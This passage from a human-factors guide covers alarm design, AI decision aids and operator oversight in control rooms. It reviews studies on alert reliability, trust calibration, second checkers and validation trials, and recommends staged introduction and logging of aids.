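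Sound can also help people notice changes on a busy screen. In Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues' *Pip and Pop*, 32 students watched a simulated radar screen for aircraft that turned hostile. In some conditions, a tone sounded when an aircraft changed, but it did not indicate which one. The students detected 88% of the changes with the tone and 81% without it. With the tone, they also responded about half a second sooner and left fewer aircraft unclassified in their main task.

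In the experiment, the tone was never a false alarm and was the only sound. In a control room with conversation, telephones and 40 alarms an hour, the benefit would probably be smaller, and each false alarm would interrupt other work. It makes sense to reserve sound and vibration for the few alarms that need action within minutes.

### Using AI to filter alarms and detect missed ones

Software can hide or group alarms during a flood so that operators see only the important ones. EPRI's trial assistant for grid alarms is a step in this direction. But such a filter can also make mistakes. Suppose 5 of the 275 alarms in a flood need action, and a filter displays 95% of the alarms that need action and 5% of the others. The operator would see about 18 alarms instead of 275. But if the filter's errors are independent, it would hide at least one of the five alarms that need action in 23% of such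 floods.

The filter's errors may also cluster in the worst cases. A model trained on past alarm floods has seen few examples of a rare fault and may treat that fault's alarms as noise. The filter should therefore move the alarms it suppresses to a secondary list that the operator can open in one action, and never delete them. The designer should also exempt the highest-priority alarms from filtering.

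AI can also help after an alarm appears, by recognising that the operator has not noticed it. Li and Li's *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* applies machine learning to eye movements in a simulated control task to identify three kinds of failure: the controller does not see the warning, looks straight at it without registering it, or sees it but misunderstands it. Li, Li and Lyu (2025) continue this work on air traffic warnings.

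A sound may help a controller who has not looked at a warning, while one who has misunderstood it needs clearer text. Repeating every unanswered alarm would add to an alarm flood. Eye tracking can reveal that an operator overlooked an alarm, but Foroughi and colleagues' results imply that this method is limited, because when the aid itself misses an event, there is no alarm to overlook.

### Reviewing the alarms

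Most sites inherit their alarms from equipment suppliers and past projects, so they have to work through an existing list. EPRI's guide for nuclear plants includes a checklist for defining individual alarms and advice on an alarm strategy for the whole plant. The guide favours simple methods that make alarms more useful during upsets without a huge investment.

1. Justify each alarm. The reviewers write down what the operator should do when it sounds, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing. A line at 120% that needs rerouting within 15 minutes qualifies. A message that a pump has started as planned does not, and belongs in a log. It saves time to begin with the busiest points. If a desk gets 40 alarms an hour and ten points produce 28 of them, correcting those ten brings the rate down to 12.
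2. Rank the alarms that remain by the severity of the consequences and the time available. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 5% should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. On a plant with 4,000 points, that means about 200 high-priority alarms. If every department insists that its own alarms are urgent, the ranking will not help anyone during a flood.
3. Suppress alarms that add no information in a given state. When a pump stops, one alarm for the pump can replace those for low flow and low pressure downstream. A load that hovers around 120% can set off the same alarm again and again, which engineers can prevent by resetting it only once the load falls below 115%. Suppression should end automatically when the pump restarts. The reviewers also need to ask what else could cause the hidden alarms, since low pressure behind a stopped pump might also come from a leak.
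4. Test the new settings. Engineers can replay the log of a past upset and count how many alarms each operator would have received in every ten minutes, and whether the important ones would still have appeared. Operators then work through the same upset in a simulator. The test should include a failure of the alarm system itself, like the one at FirstEnergy in 2003.

The simulator test needs measures of performance as well as operators' opinions. A study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compared several alarm designs and found few significant effects on the plant or on operators' performance. Those effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. Operators' ratings differed more clearly between the designs.

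The researchers explain that all the designs were fairly good and that the operators changed how they gathered information to make up for the differences. Mumaw and colleagues had observed similar behavior in working plants. Because skilled operators can compensate for bad alarm settings during easy upsets, a reviewer who tests only those could wrongly conclude that the settings hardly matter. The test should include at least one upset severe enough that operators no longer have time to compensate.

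## Testing whether laboratory findings hold in a control room

Most of the figures on trust, displays and alarms come from students or online volunteers who worked with an unfamiliar aid for about an hour. Before applying these figures, site managers need to know whether they are likely to be too high or too low for their own operators. The table shows how each difference between the studies and a control room is expected to shift the figures if everything else stayed the same.

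| Typical experiment | Working post | Probable shift |
|---|---|---|
| Students or volunteers | Trained staff | The experiment overstates how much an aid improves detection |
| Events in up to half of the trials | Events in 1% of checks or fewer | It overstates how readily people act on alarms and understates how often they overlook an aid's misses |
| About an hour with the aid | Months or years | It overstates how much people confuse one aid with another, but may understate complacency |
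| No consequences | Accidents, delays and blame | It understates how much people check for themselves |
| Separately programmed errors | Aids that share sensors, forecasts or software | It overstates how much agreement between aids is worth |
| Advice and answer on one screen | Advice to find, check and pass on by telephone | It overstates how often people carry out good advice |

Some of these differences have opposite effects. For example, rare events should make operators less attentive than students, while real consequences should make them more attentive. Nobody can therefore correct a laboratory figure by calculation alone, and a site needs evidence from working operators.

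### Airport screeners with a detection aid

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, had 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students each judge 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time. It flagged every bag with a weapon, but it also flagged some harmless bags and sometimes outlined the wrong object in a bag with a weapon. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table are rough values calculated from the average d' and c.

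| Measure | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Hit rate | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Weapons marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The aid clearly improved the students' sensitivity but not the screeners'. This is expected, since people already good at a task have less to gain. However, with 15 people in each of the four groups, the difference in benefit between students and screeners was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

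The aid lowered professional screeners' threshold for reporting a weapon, so they probably reported about 8 more of every 100 weapons and raised about 3 more false alarms per 100 harmless bags. A buyer who looked only at d' would miss this and conclude that the aid was useless to professionals. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe the shift as fewer reports of weapons, but their values of c imply more. The share of weapons that screeners marked in the right place rose by only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For some of the extra hits, screeners therefore probably clicked on the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon, and a hand search might still find it.

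Screeners answered "weapon" after 76% of the aid's alarms and students after 58%. When the aid was silent, screeners answered "no weapon" 96% of the time and students 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped the screeners judge the aid's reliability. But most of the gap may exist because the screeners were right more often, as with the agreement rates in Ross's experiment. If both groups had ignored the aid, and its false alarms and misses were equally common, screeners would still have agreed with about 62% of its alarms and students with about 41%. Actual agreement was 14 points higher than this for screeners and 17 points higher for students, so the aid seems to have influenced the students slightly more.

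Trust ratings showed none of this. Both groups rated their trust in the aid at about 4 out of 7, although three of the 15 screeners had chosen to work without its cues throughout. Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more. The 12 screeners who used the aid showed no such link, but a moderate one could easily go undetected in so small a group.

This was a laboratory task with real screeners, but weapons appeared more often than they would at a checkpoint. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and the aid marks a quarter of the harmless bags. It would mark about 250 harmless bags for every real weapon. Screeners probably wouldn't keep agreeing with three out of four alarms under those conditions, so a site should not apply the compliance figures from this task to a checkpoint.

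### Signallers who work with automatic route setting

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has run on parts of the British rail network for decades. It sets the routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It acts without waiting for a person, so it is not an aid in the sense used here, but the signallers who watch it can step in at any time. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers at eight workstations, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. All the signallers had used ARS for at least five years.

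On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on matters unrelated to signalling, such as chatting. Individuals differed widely, even at the same workstation and time of day. Monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% and intervention from 1% to 19%. Nobody left the desk for three minutes or more. This seems inconsistent with the idea that years of reliable automation make people stop watching, although a researcher sitting beside the desk may have made the signallers more diligent than usual.

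The signallers who intervened least had more trust in ARS and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. This fits the laboratory finding that people use automation more when they trust it. There was no detectable link between trust and time spent monitoring, but the comparison was between groups of six and eight people, so it could have revealed only a large difference.

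Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding mattered most, whereas laboratory studies had pointed to reliability and competence. The two results are compatible because experimenters vary reliability on purpose, while these signallers all worked with the same dependable system. Reliability could therefore explain little of why some signallers intervened more than others. A control room would probably have removed a system as poor as some laboratory aids.

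Balfe and colleagues also found nine significant links, but with 19 statements and three kinds of activity, about three would be expected by chance alone. A single 90-minute session may also put a signaller in the wrong group. Of the three signallers who happened to be observed twice, one behaved almost identically both times, one differed because of disruption, and one intervened far more on one day than on the other for no apparent reason.

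The signallers also worked differently from most laboratory participants, who can only switch automation on or off. They rarely switched ARS off. Instead, they disabled it on one stretch of track or set a route before it could. A log that records only whether ARS is on would miss nearly all of these interventions. A site should therefore record partial overrides, such as changing an alarm's limit while leaving the alarm active.

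### Controllers and real conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when the software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. If the cry-wolf effect holds here, many false alerts should weaken controllers' responses to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested this on radar records of 495 alerts from working control centres. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

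Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) gives nearly the same figures for 497 alerts from five facilities. It adds that more false alerts were not associated with more losses of the required distance between aircraft. The two papers almost certainly describe the same data, so they count as one study.

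Five facilities are few for such a comparison, and they probably also differed in traffic and airspace. Still, the result is an exception to the laboratory pattern, probably because controllers watch the traffic continually, as Allendoerfer and colleagues described, and so can often tell at once whether an alert is false. A grid operator with 20 lines, by contrast, looks at most of them only when an alarm sounds. The finding is therefore reassuring for posts where operators follow every channel continuously, but much less so for others.

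Wickens and colleagues found that even the controllers leaned on the software when a conflict between two aircraft was hard to picture. In these cases, where their own judgement was weakest, they relied more on the absence of an alert and responded less to the alerts they received. A validation test should include such cases, because operators may look independent of an aid as long as the problems are easy.

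The laboratory evidence on false alarms is also mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe report a cockpit experiment in which an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the second task. They concluded that misses seemed to be the more harmful error.

How many alerts are unhelpful depends on the definition. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that nuisances made up 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft en route, 44% of conflict alerts at facilities handling aircraft near airports, and 91% of low-altitude warnings en route. A nuisance alert can be technically correct but useless, for example if the controller has already acted. This may explain why the 62% is higher than the 45% above. The estimate also rests partly on whether controllers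 responded, so it could count a real alert as a nuisance if the controller neglected it.

The range of false-alarm rates that Wickens and colleagues studied is a poor guide to much worse systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. Controllers there saw a real alert only about once every five or six months, so they had almost no chance to learn that an alert can matter.

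### Recommendations that need a telephone call

ADA-PMB is an assistant that advises German train dispatchers on how to resolve conflicts between trains, for example by letting a fast train overtake a slow one. DB InfraGO, which runs the network, first piloted it on Berlin's suburban railway in 2020. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artificial intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the assistant was active in four regions by 2025.

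In *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, Zieger and Richta (2025) explain that a dispatcher has to read each recommendation in a separate window, find the trains in the main control system, decide whether the idea is sensible and then telephone the signal setter who controls that stretch of track. As a result, good advice often goes unused, especially under heavy stress with many conflicts, which are the situations DB InfraGO built the assistant for.

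Balfe and colleagues found that signallers' telephone calls lasted 28 seconds on average. If a dispatcher makes one such call for each recommendation and needs another 20 seconds to find and judge the conflict, 75 recommendations take an hour. DB InfraGO plans to show the advice inside the main system and send accepted measures to the signaller electronically, so that the dispatcher and signaller need to talk only when they disagree.

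Zieger and Richta do not report how many recommendations dispatchers carried out, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect only anonymous opinions. Even so, the case shows a gap in most experiments, which end when the participant clicks on an answer. Low use in the control room may have nothing to do with trust. A trial can test this only if it includes the whole task, including the telephone call and the person at the other end.

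### Consequences and shared inputs

Working operators know that a mistake can delay trains or endanger aircraft, which could explain the signallers' short absences and the controllers' early action. But these operators also had years of training and supervisors nearby, and the studies cannot separate the effects of training and supervision from the effect of consequences. Paying laboratory participants a small bonus for correct answers is a weak substitute for responsibility for an accident.

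The best evidence on aids that share inputs comes from incidents such as FirstEnergy's alarm failure and the wrong forecast at the Dutch grid desk. A trial that plants errors in one aid at a time cannot reproduce either case. The tester has to corrupt the shared input and let the error reach every aid that depends on it.

### Trials of AI recommendations

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GridOptions, the AI tool at the Dutch grid desk, in the control room with all eight of its users at the time. The operators worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the next day's overloaded hours. Nobody failed a task, four operators needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The average for trust in AI tools was 69.

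Three of the operators then used the tool more freely. They rated its usability at 92 and their workload at zero, which suggests an unusually calm session. The researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first part. The test included no poor recommendations and no comparison without the tool, so it shows that senior operators can use GridOptions, but not that they make better decisions with it or would notice its mistakes.

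The study of the simulated formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier had more participants but fewer professionals. Most of the 92 participants were engineering students. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, they dealt with three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the first fault, the group without alarm priorities rated the support for telling priorities apart at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 in the other groups. This difference shows little more than that people notice when a feature is missing.

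The group with an AI aid rated the written procedures about as highly as the group that had the same procedures on screen without AI. Amazu and colleagues infer that adding AI does not harm the other support, but similar ratings from about 20 people per group are not enough to show this. The AI aid could have changed how often or how well people used the procedures without changing their ratings. All groups faced the faults in the same order, so their lower ratings for the third fault could reflect its difficulty or their fatigue.

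The European project AI4REALNET, which helped fund the GridOptions evaluation, is developing tests for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and software that imitates failures and cyberattacks. The report includes plans to measure trust and workload but no results from operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, scheduled the project software's integration at RTE, the French grid operator, for April 2026 and the software's last release for March 2027.

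In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, British researchers assess two AI agents controlling simulated traffic, using an adapted version of the exam for trainee controllers (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Developers may practise on about 30 scenarios but do not see the ones used in the exam. An instructor watches three half-hour runs, grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and justifies each grade in writing. A certified assessor then decides the result, treating a repeated flaw as more serious than an isolated one.

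At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by AI agents, to check the grading. This is good practice for any trial in which experts judge performance. But the agents controlled the traffic alone, and the exam left out communication and human factors. A site that buys an aid has to test both, since its operator will still make the decision.

### A validation procedure

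The following procedure tests the operator together with all the sources at the desk. It uses hidden scenarios and independent graders, as the controllers' exam does, and adds what the trials above lacked.

1. Write down the pass mark before the test. For a grid desk, it could be that operators with the aid start to relieve at least 90% of overloads within ten minutes, and are no slower than they are now.
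2. Choose the scenarios from the site's own logs, including ordinary shifts, past incidents and near misses. Add a few incidents from other sites. Keep at least half of the scenarios secret from the supplier and the operators.
3. Plant failures of the aids and conflicts between sources, as in the table below. Most scenarios should still contain no failure, or operators will come to expect one.
4. Let each operator work both with and without the new aid, on scenarios of similar difficulty. "Without" means the desk as it is today, not an empty screen. Half of the operators should start with the aid and half without it, so that practice does not favour either.
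5. Calculate how the aid would have scored alone on the same scenarios. A comparison with unaided work would not reveal operators who do worse than the aid by itself.
6. Record behaviour first and ask for ratings afterwards. The log should contain each decision, its time, the readings the operator opened and the calls they made. To test understanding, stop the simulation now and then and ask what the aid will do next.
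7. Have at least two experienced people grade the decisions independently, from recordings that do not reveal whether the aid was on where this is possible.

| Planted situation | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|
| A line is overloaded and its alarm stays silent | Minutes until the operator notices, and which reading revealed it |
| An alarm sounds because of a faulty meter | Whether the operator checks a separate meter before switching |
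| One wrong forecast misleads two tools | Whether the operator treats their agreement as confirmation |
| A colleague reports an overload and the alarm is silent | Whether the operator tests the alarm |
| The whole alarm system stops | Minutes until somebody suspects it |
| The aid gives good advice during a busy period | Whether the operator carries it out, including the telephone call |

The comparison in step 4 needs more events than people at most sites expect. If operators deal with 80% of overloads in time without the aid and 90% with it, the test needs about 200 independent overloads in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Twelve operators would each have to handle 17 overloads with the aid and 17 without, which would take each of them more than eight hours at one overload every 15 minutes. A site that can run only a quarter as many overloads should use the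 comparison just to look for large problems.

### How many faultless trials are enough

Suppose the site plants 30 silent alarms and the operators notice every overload. This looks excellent, but the true rate at which they overlook such failures need not be zero. If the rate is p, the chance of a perfect record in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record only 5% of the time:

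p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If operators miss no errors in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation, in this case 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, operators need 299 trials without a miss, and more trials if they miss any.

| Failures overlooked | Highest plausible rate after 30 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
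|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 299 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 473 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 628 |

The site has to choose the number of trials in advance. A team that plans 299, sees one oversight and then continues to 473 has given itself two chances to pass. Good operators may also fail the test. If they overlook one failure in 200, half the maximum acceptable rate, they have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an oversight.

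It takes far fewer trials to show that a desk misses its target than to show that it meets the target. If the true oversight rate were 1%, two or more oversights in 30 trials would occur less than 4% of the time. Two oversights in 30 trials are therefore good evidence that the desk misses its target, and the site can stop testing and change the display or the alarms before it spends money on hundreds more trials.

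The formula assumes that all operators are equally good, which is doubtful given the differences between the signallers. Suppose that four of a site's 40 operators overlook 10% of failures and the rest overlook none, so that the average is 1%. The site tests ten operators, chosen at random, with 30 failures each. The chance that they notice all 300 failures is about 32%, mainly because the ten often include none of the four. If every operator overlooked 1% of failures, the chance would be about 5%. Testing many operators a few times is therefore better than testing a few operators many times, and testing everyone who will work at the desk is best.

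### What a simulator can establish about rare events

A simulator can produce rare events much more often than they occur in a control room. At the desk with 20 lines from the earlier calculations, an overload without an alarm occurs less than once per 12-hour shift. Collecting 299 of them at that rate would take about 415 shifts. If the simulator produces one every ten minutes, collecting the same number takes about 50 hours, which ten operators can share at five hours each.

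An operator who meets a silent alarm every ten minutes learns to look for silent alarms. The measured rate of overlooked failures is therefore probably too low for a quiet night shift, when operators are less likely to expect them. In the *Near-Perfect Automation* experiment, most participants overlooked the automation's only miss, which suggests how large the difference could be.

The best measure of how operators handle an unexpected failure is each operator's response to their first one, after a long period in which everything has worked. Each operator can provide only one such response. If all 20 operators at a site notice their first silent alarm, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%. A site should report these first responses separately from later ones. New staff and refresher training can add data over the years.

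The simulator also cannot measure how often failures happen in real operation, so that rate has to come from logs. The desk has about 14 overloads per shift, and the aid misses 5% of them. If operators overlook 9.5% of those misses, one overload goes unnoticed about every 15 shifts, compared with about every 140 shifts if they overlook 1%. A perfect record in 30 trials cannot distinguish between these two rates. Both estimates also assume that the planted overloads are as hard to notice as the ones the aid really misses. If the tester plants sudden jumps in load but the aid mostly misses slow increases, the simulator results will overstate how well operators catch the aid's misses.

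Finally, a simulator contains only failures that someone has thought of or that have already happened. It can show whether operators notice a dead alarm system, but only if the tester includes one. The site can ask maintenance staff, software engineers and operators separately how they would make the desk fail without anyone noticing. Their combined answers should make a longer list than any one group would write, and the site can add the most damaging suggestions to the secret scenarios.

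## Putting an aid into service and keeping it under review

Because some faults appear only in service, a new aid should begin with little influence on decisions and gain more as its record grows.

### From shadow running to full use

In shadow running, the new aid receives live data and writes its judgements to a log that operators do not see. Engineers compare the log with what happened on the network to measure the aid's hit and false-alarm rates at this site and how much it adds to the existing aids.

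The desk with 20 lines from the earlier calculations has 1,440 checks and about 14 overloads in a 12-hour shift. Its existing alarms report 95% of the overloads and sound in 5% of the checks without one. A new aid with the same rates, whose errors were independent of the existing alarms' errors, would report about 0.7 overloads per shift that those alarms miss. It would also sound about 68 times while they are silent, and responding to those 68 alarms at eight minutes each would take nine hours. If engineers set the new aid more strictly, at 80% hits and 0.7% false alarms, it would still report about 0.6 of the missed overloads but sound only 10 times on its own. An aid that joins an existing one can therefore often have a higher threshold than it would need alone.

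About 800 overloads occur in four weeks at a desk staffed day and night. The existing alarms miss about 40 of them, and only these 40 can show whether the new aid catches overloads that the alarms miss. If it reports 38 of them, its true hit rate on such cases is probably between 83% and 99%. Four summer weeks are a poor guide to winter loads, so engineers should also run the aid on the previous winter's data.

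Operators can distort the comparison without knowing it. If the new aid warns at 12:00 and an operator happens to relieve the line at 12:05, no overload occurs and the warning is logged as a false alarm. Reviewers should set such cases aside and simulate how the load would have changed without the operator's action.

Shadow running cannot show how operators respond to the advice, so the aid should gain authority in stages. The site needs to set numerical values for the conditions in the table before each stage begins.

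| Stage | What operators receive | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | The aid reports enough of the overloads that existing alarms miss, with a tolerable number of extra alarms |
| On request | Advice they can open for planned work | All operators have finished the training, and their decisions are no worse or slower than before |
| On display | Advice beside the other sources, without a sound | In the simulator, operators reject enough of the wrong advice and answer other alarms as fast as before |
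| Full use | Audible alarms, and a place for the aid in the rules on which source prevails | None, but reviews continue |

An aid that later begins to act on its own, as Swissgrid's tool did, needs a new safety assessment. Sites should also add one aid at a time. If two are added in the same month and response times rise, nobody can tell which one caused the increase. A site with two similar desks can introduce the aid at one and use the other for comparison.

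### Training with the aid's failures

Operators who have only seen an aid succeed may not recognise its failures. Before the aid goes on display, they should practise with the same kinds of failure as in the simulator trial, and with two more cases:

- The aid stops working, and its last output remains on the screen.
- It recommends the right action on the basis of wrong data, so the same fault could lead to bad advice the next day.

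Every second training exercise may contain a failure, and practice with so many failures can make trainees distrust a good aid. The trainer should therefore tell them the real failure rates. In service, the grid aid misses an overload in only about 1 of every 1,900 checks in which it gives no warning.

Operators also need regular practice without the aid, because they must do its work when it fails. This is especially important for staff who joined after the aid was introduced and have never done the job without it. For the same reason, a site should not reduce staffing as soon as it introduces an aid. At its strict setting, the new aid adds more than an hour of work per shift, and the site should confirm in the log any work saved elsewhere before relying on that saving.

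### Whether a second checker helps

A site could assign a second person to check the same aid. If each person independently misses 20% of the aid's errors, both will miss only 4%. But people may put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested 36 people in a simulated chemical control room. Over about 48 minutes, an automatic system assessed a reaction chamber 144 times and announced each time what it would do. To check it fully, participants had to open two raw readings while also ordering chemicals and exchanging coolant. Some were solely responsible for the checks. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was making the same checks and that only their joint result would count.

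| Who checked | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| At least one member of the pair | 125 | 87% |
| At least one member, if both had checked as much as a person alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Pairs did not make significantly more checks in total than one person (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second checker. But pairs left 19 of the system's judgements unchecked, compared with 32 for one person, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit of that size. Still, the second person added only about half the checks they could have. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and those in pairs slightly less.

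Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people check less when they share the task. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel confirmed this with 46 people in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). Those who shared the task were also more likely to miss unexpected failures of the automation. The effect was smaller among people who expected individual feedback afterwards.

Individual feedback made a larger difference in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task and expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair found no more than one person did. When people sharing the task expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs found more failures than one person did. If an operator working alone notices 80% of an aid's errors, a 25% drop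 leaves 60%. If two operators miss errors independently, they would together notice 84% with the drop and 96% without it.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects and missed five near the end. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Robot and student together still found about 98% of all the defects, assuming the students kept the robot's correct marks. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their effort as high, so the students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without paying enough attention. A record of what they uncovered would not have shown this.

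Pairs did much better in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), where participants searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter. In the first experiment, two people inspected the same images one after the other without seeing each other's marks. Together they found 71% of the letters, while one person found 40%. Two independent people who each found 40% would have found about 65% together, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person.

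In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a highly reliable first inspector. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last block of images, where the marks were missing, pairs would have found 67% of the letters. This figure only approximates what real pairs would achieve, because it combines first inspectors with second inspectors who had seen scripted marks.

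The difference from the chemical control room probably has two causes. A diligent person can check every judgement of an automatic system, so a second person can add little, whereas even careful people overlooked most of the letters. The inspectors also had no other tasks. Cymek reports that in an earlier study with several parallel tasks, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results put in much less effort, although those pairs still found more defects than one person.

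How the two people work together also matters. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Everyone had a partner, so the experiment does not show whether either method is better than one person checking alone.

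A second checker is most useful when one careful person still misses many errors, the two judge separately before comparing answers, and each later learns their own results. At a grid desk, a colleague could judge a random sample of lines from the raw readings each shift, without seeing the aid's output or the operator's decision. This takes less time than having two people watch everything, and it provides data for the log.

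Adding still more people may make a crew less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### When an aid's reliability changes

A supplier's update can move an aid's threshold or replace its model, and an ageing meter can degrade its input. If a new power line halves the number of overloads, the share of the grid aid's alarms that are real falls from 16% to 9%, even though the software is the same.

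Operators may welcome a change that makes the desk less safe. If an update raises the alarm threshold of the 20 grid aids, operators will see fewer false alarms, but they cannot easily tell that the aids now miss more overloads.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested how people respond to gradual changes in an aid's reliability. They analysed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Across 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50%, which is chance level with two possible answers, to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

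Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Participants tended to adopt the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse, but only by about 2 or 3 percentage points for each 10-point change in reliability. This shift does not prove that they noticed the change. People who accept the aid's answer only when they are unsure will do so less often with a worse aid, because more of its disagreements with them will concern images they are sure about. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. In a similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

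A site therefore cannot rely on trust surveys to reveal drift. To test an update, engineers can keep a fixed set of recorded cases, for example 100 overloads and 400 quiet checks, and run the old and new versions on it before the new one goes live. The fixed set will not reveal changed conditions, so they also need a sample of recent cases. The contract should require the supplier to announce every update and to let the site return to the previous version. Two aids that back each other up should not receive updates on the same day.

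### Advice that shows its reasoning

Operators might notice a bad recommendation more easily if they could see how the aid reached it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle after comparing travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Its analysis was accurate in either 65% or 90% of missions. All participants saw the aid's scores, and half also saw which conditions, such as a thunderstorm, it had included and how much each had changed the score.

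The detailed display helped people use good advice. When a recommendation was correct, participants with this display both accepted it and correctly judged the accuracy of the analysis behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those with the simpler display. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds rather than 18.0. With the simpler display, people did worse with the less reliable aid than with the more reliable one, but the detailed display removed this difference.

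Showing participants the aid's detailed reasoning did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from a reliable aid. With the 90% reliable aid, they accepted about 35% of wrong recommendations when they saw the detailed reasoning and 33% when they did not. With the less reliable aid and the detailed display, they accepted 24%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the reasoning less closely when the aid was usually right. The more reliable aid was still the safer choice overall. If the same share of each aid's faulty analyses led to a wrong recommendation, participants with the detailed display would have accepted fewer than half as many wrong recommendations from the 90% reliable aid as from the less reliable one.

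An aid's reasoning helps an operator find errors only if the operator can compare it with another source. In the Dutch grid incident, an aid that displayed "plant output: 0 megawatts" could have alerted a colleague who knew the plant was running. An operator who had only the forecast the aid used would have seen no discrepancy. It is therefore most useful to show the few inputs that determine the recommendation, so that operators know what to check elsewhere.

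### What to record

To keep an aid under review, a site needs a log that links each judgement to what the operator did and what turned out to be true. The log should cover every source, including telephone calls from colleagues.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Overload aid for line 12, version 4.1 |
| Output and time | "Overload" at 14:27:10 |
| Main input and its age | Load of 121%, measured 20 seconds earlier |
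| What the operator could see | Advice on display, no sound |
| Operator's action and time | Opened the second meter at 14:27:40, rejected the advice at 14:28:30 |
| Outcome and evidence | No overload, according to the settled meter data |

In this example, the response time is 80 seconds. The site should track the slowest 5% of responses as well as the average, because a few very late responses can be the dangerous ones. The site also needs the random sample of silent checks described earlier.

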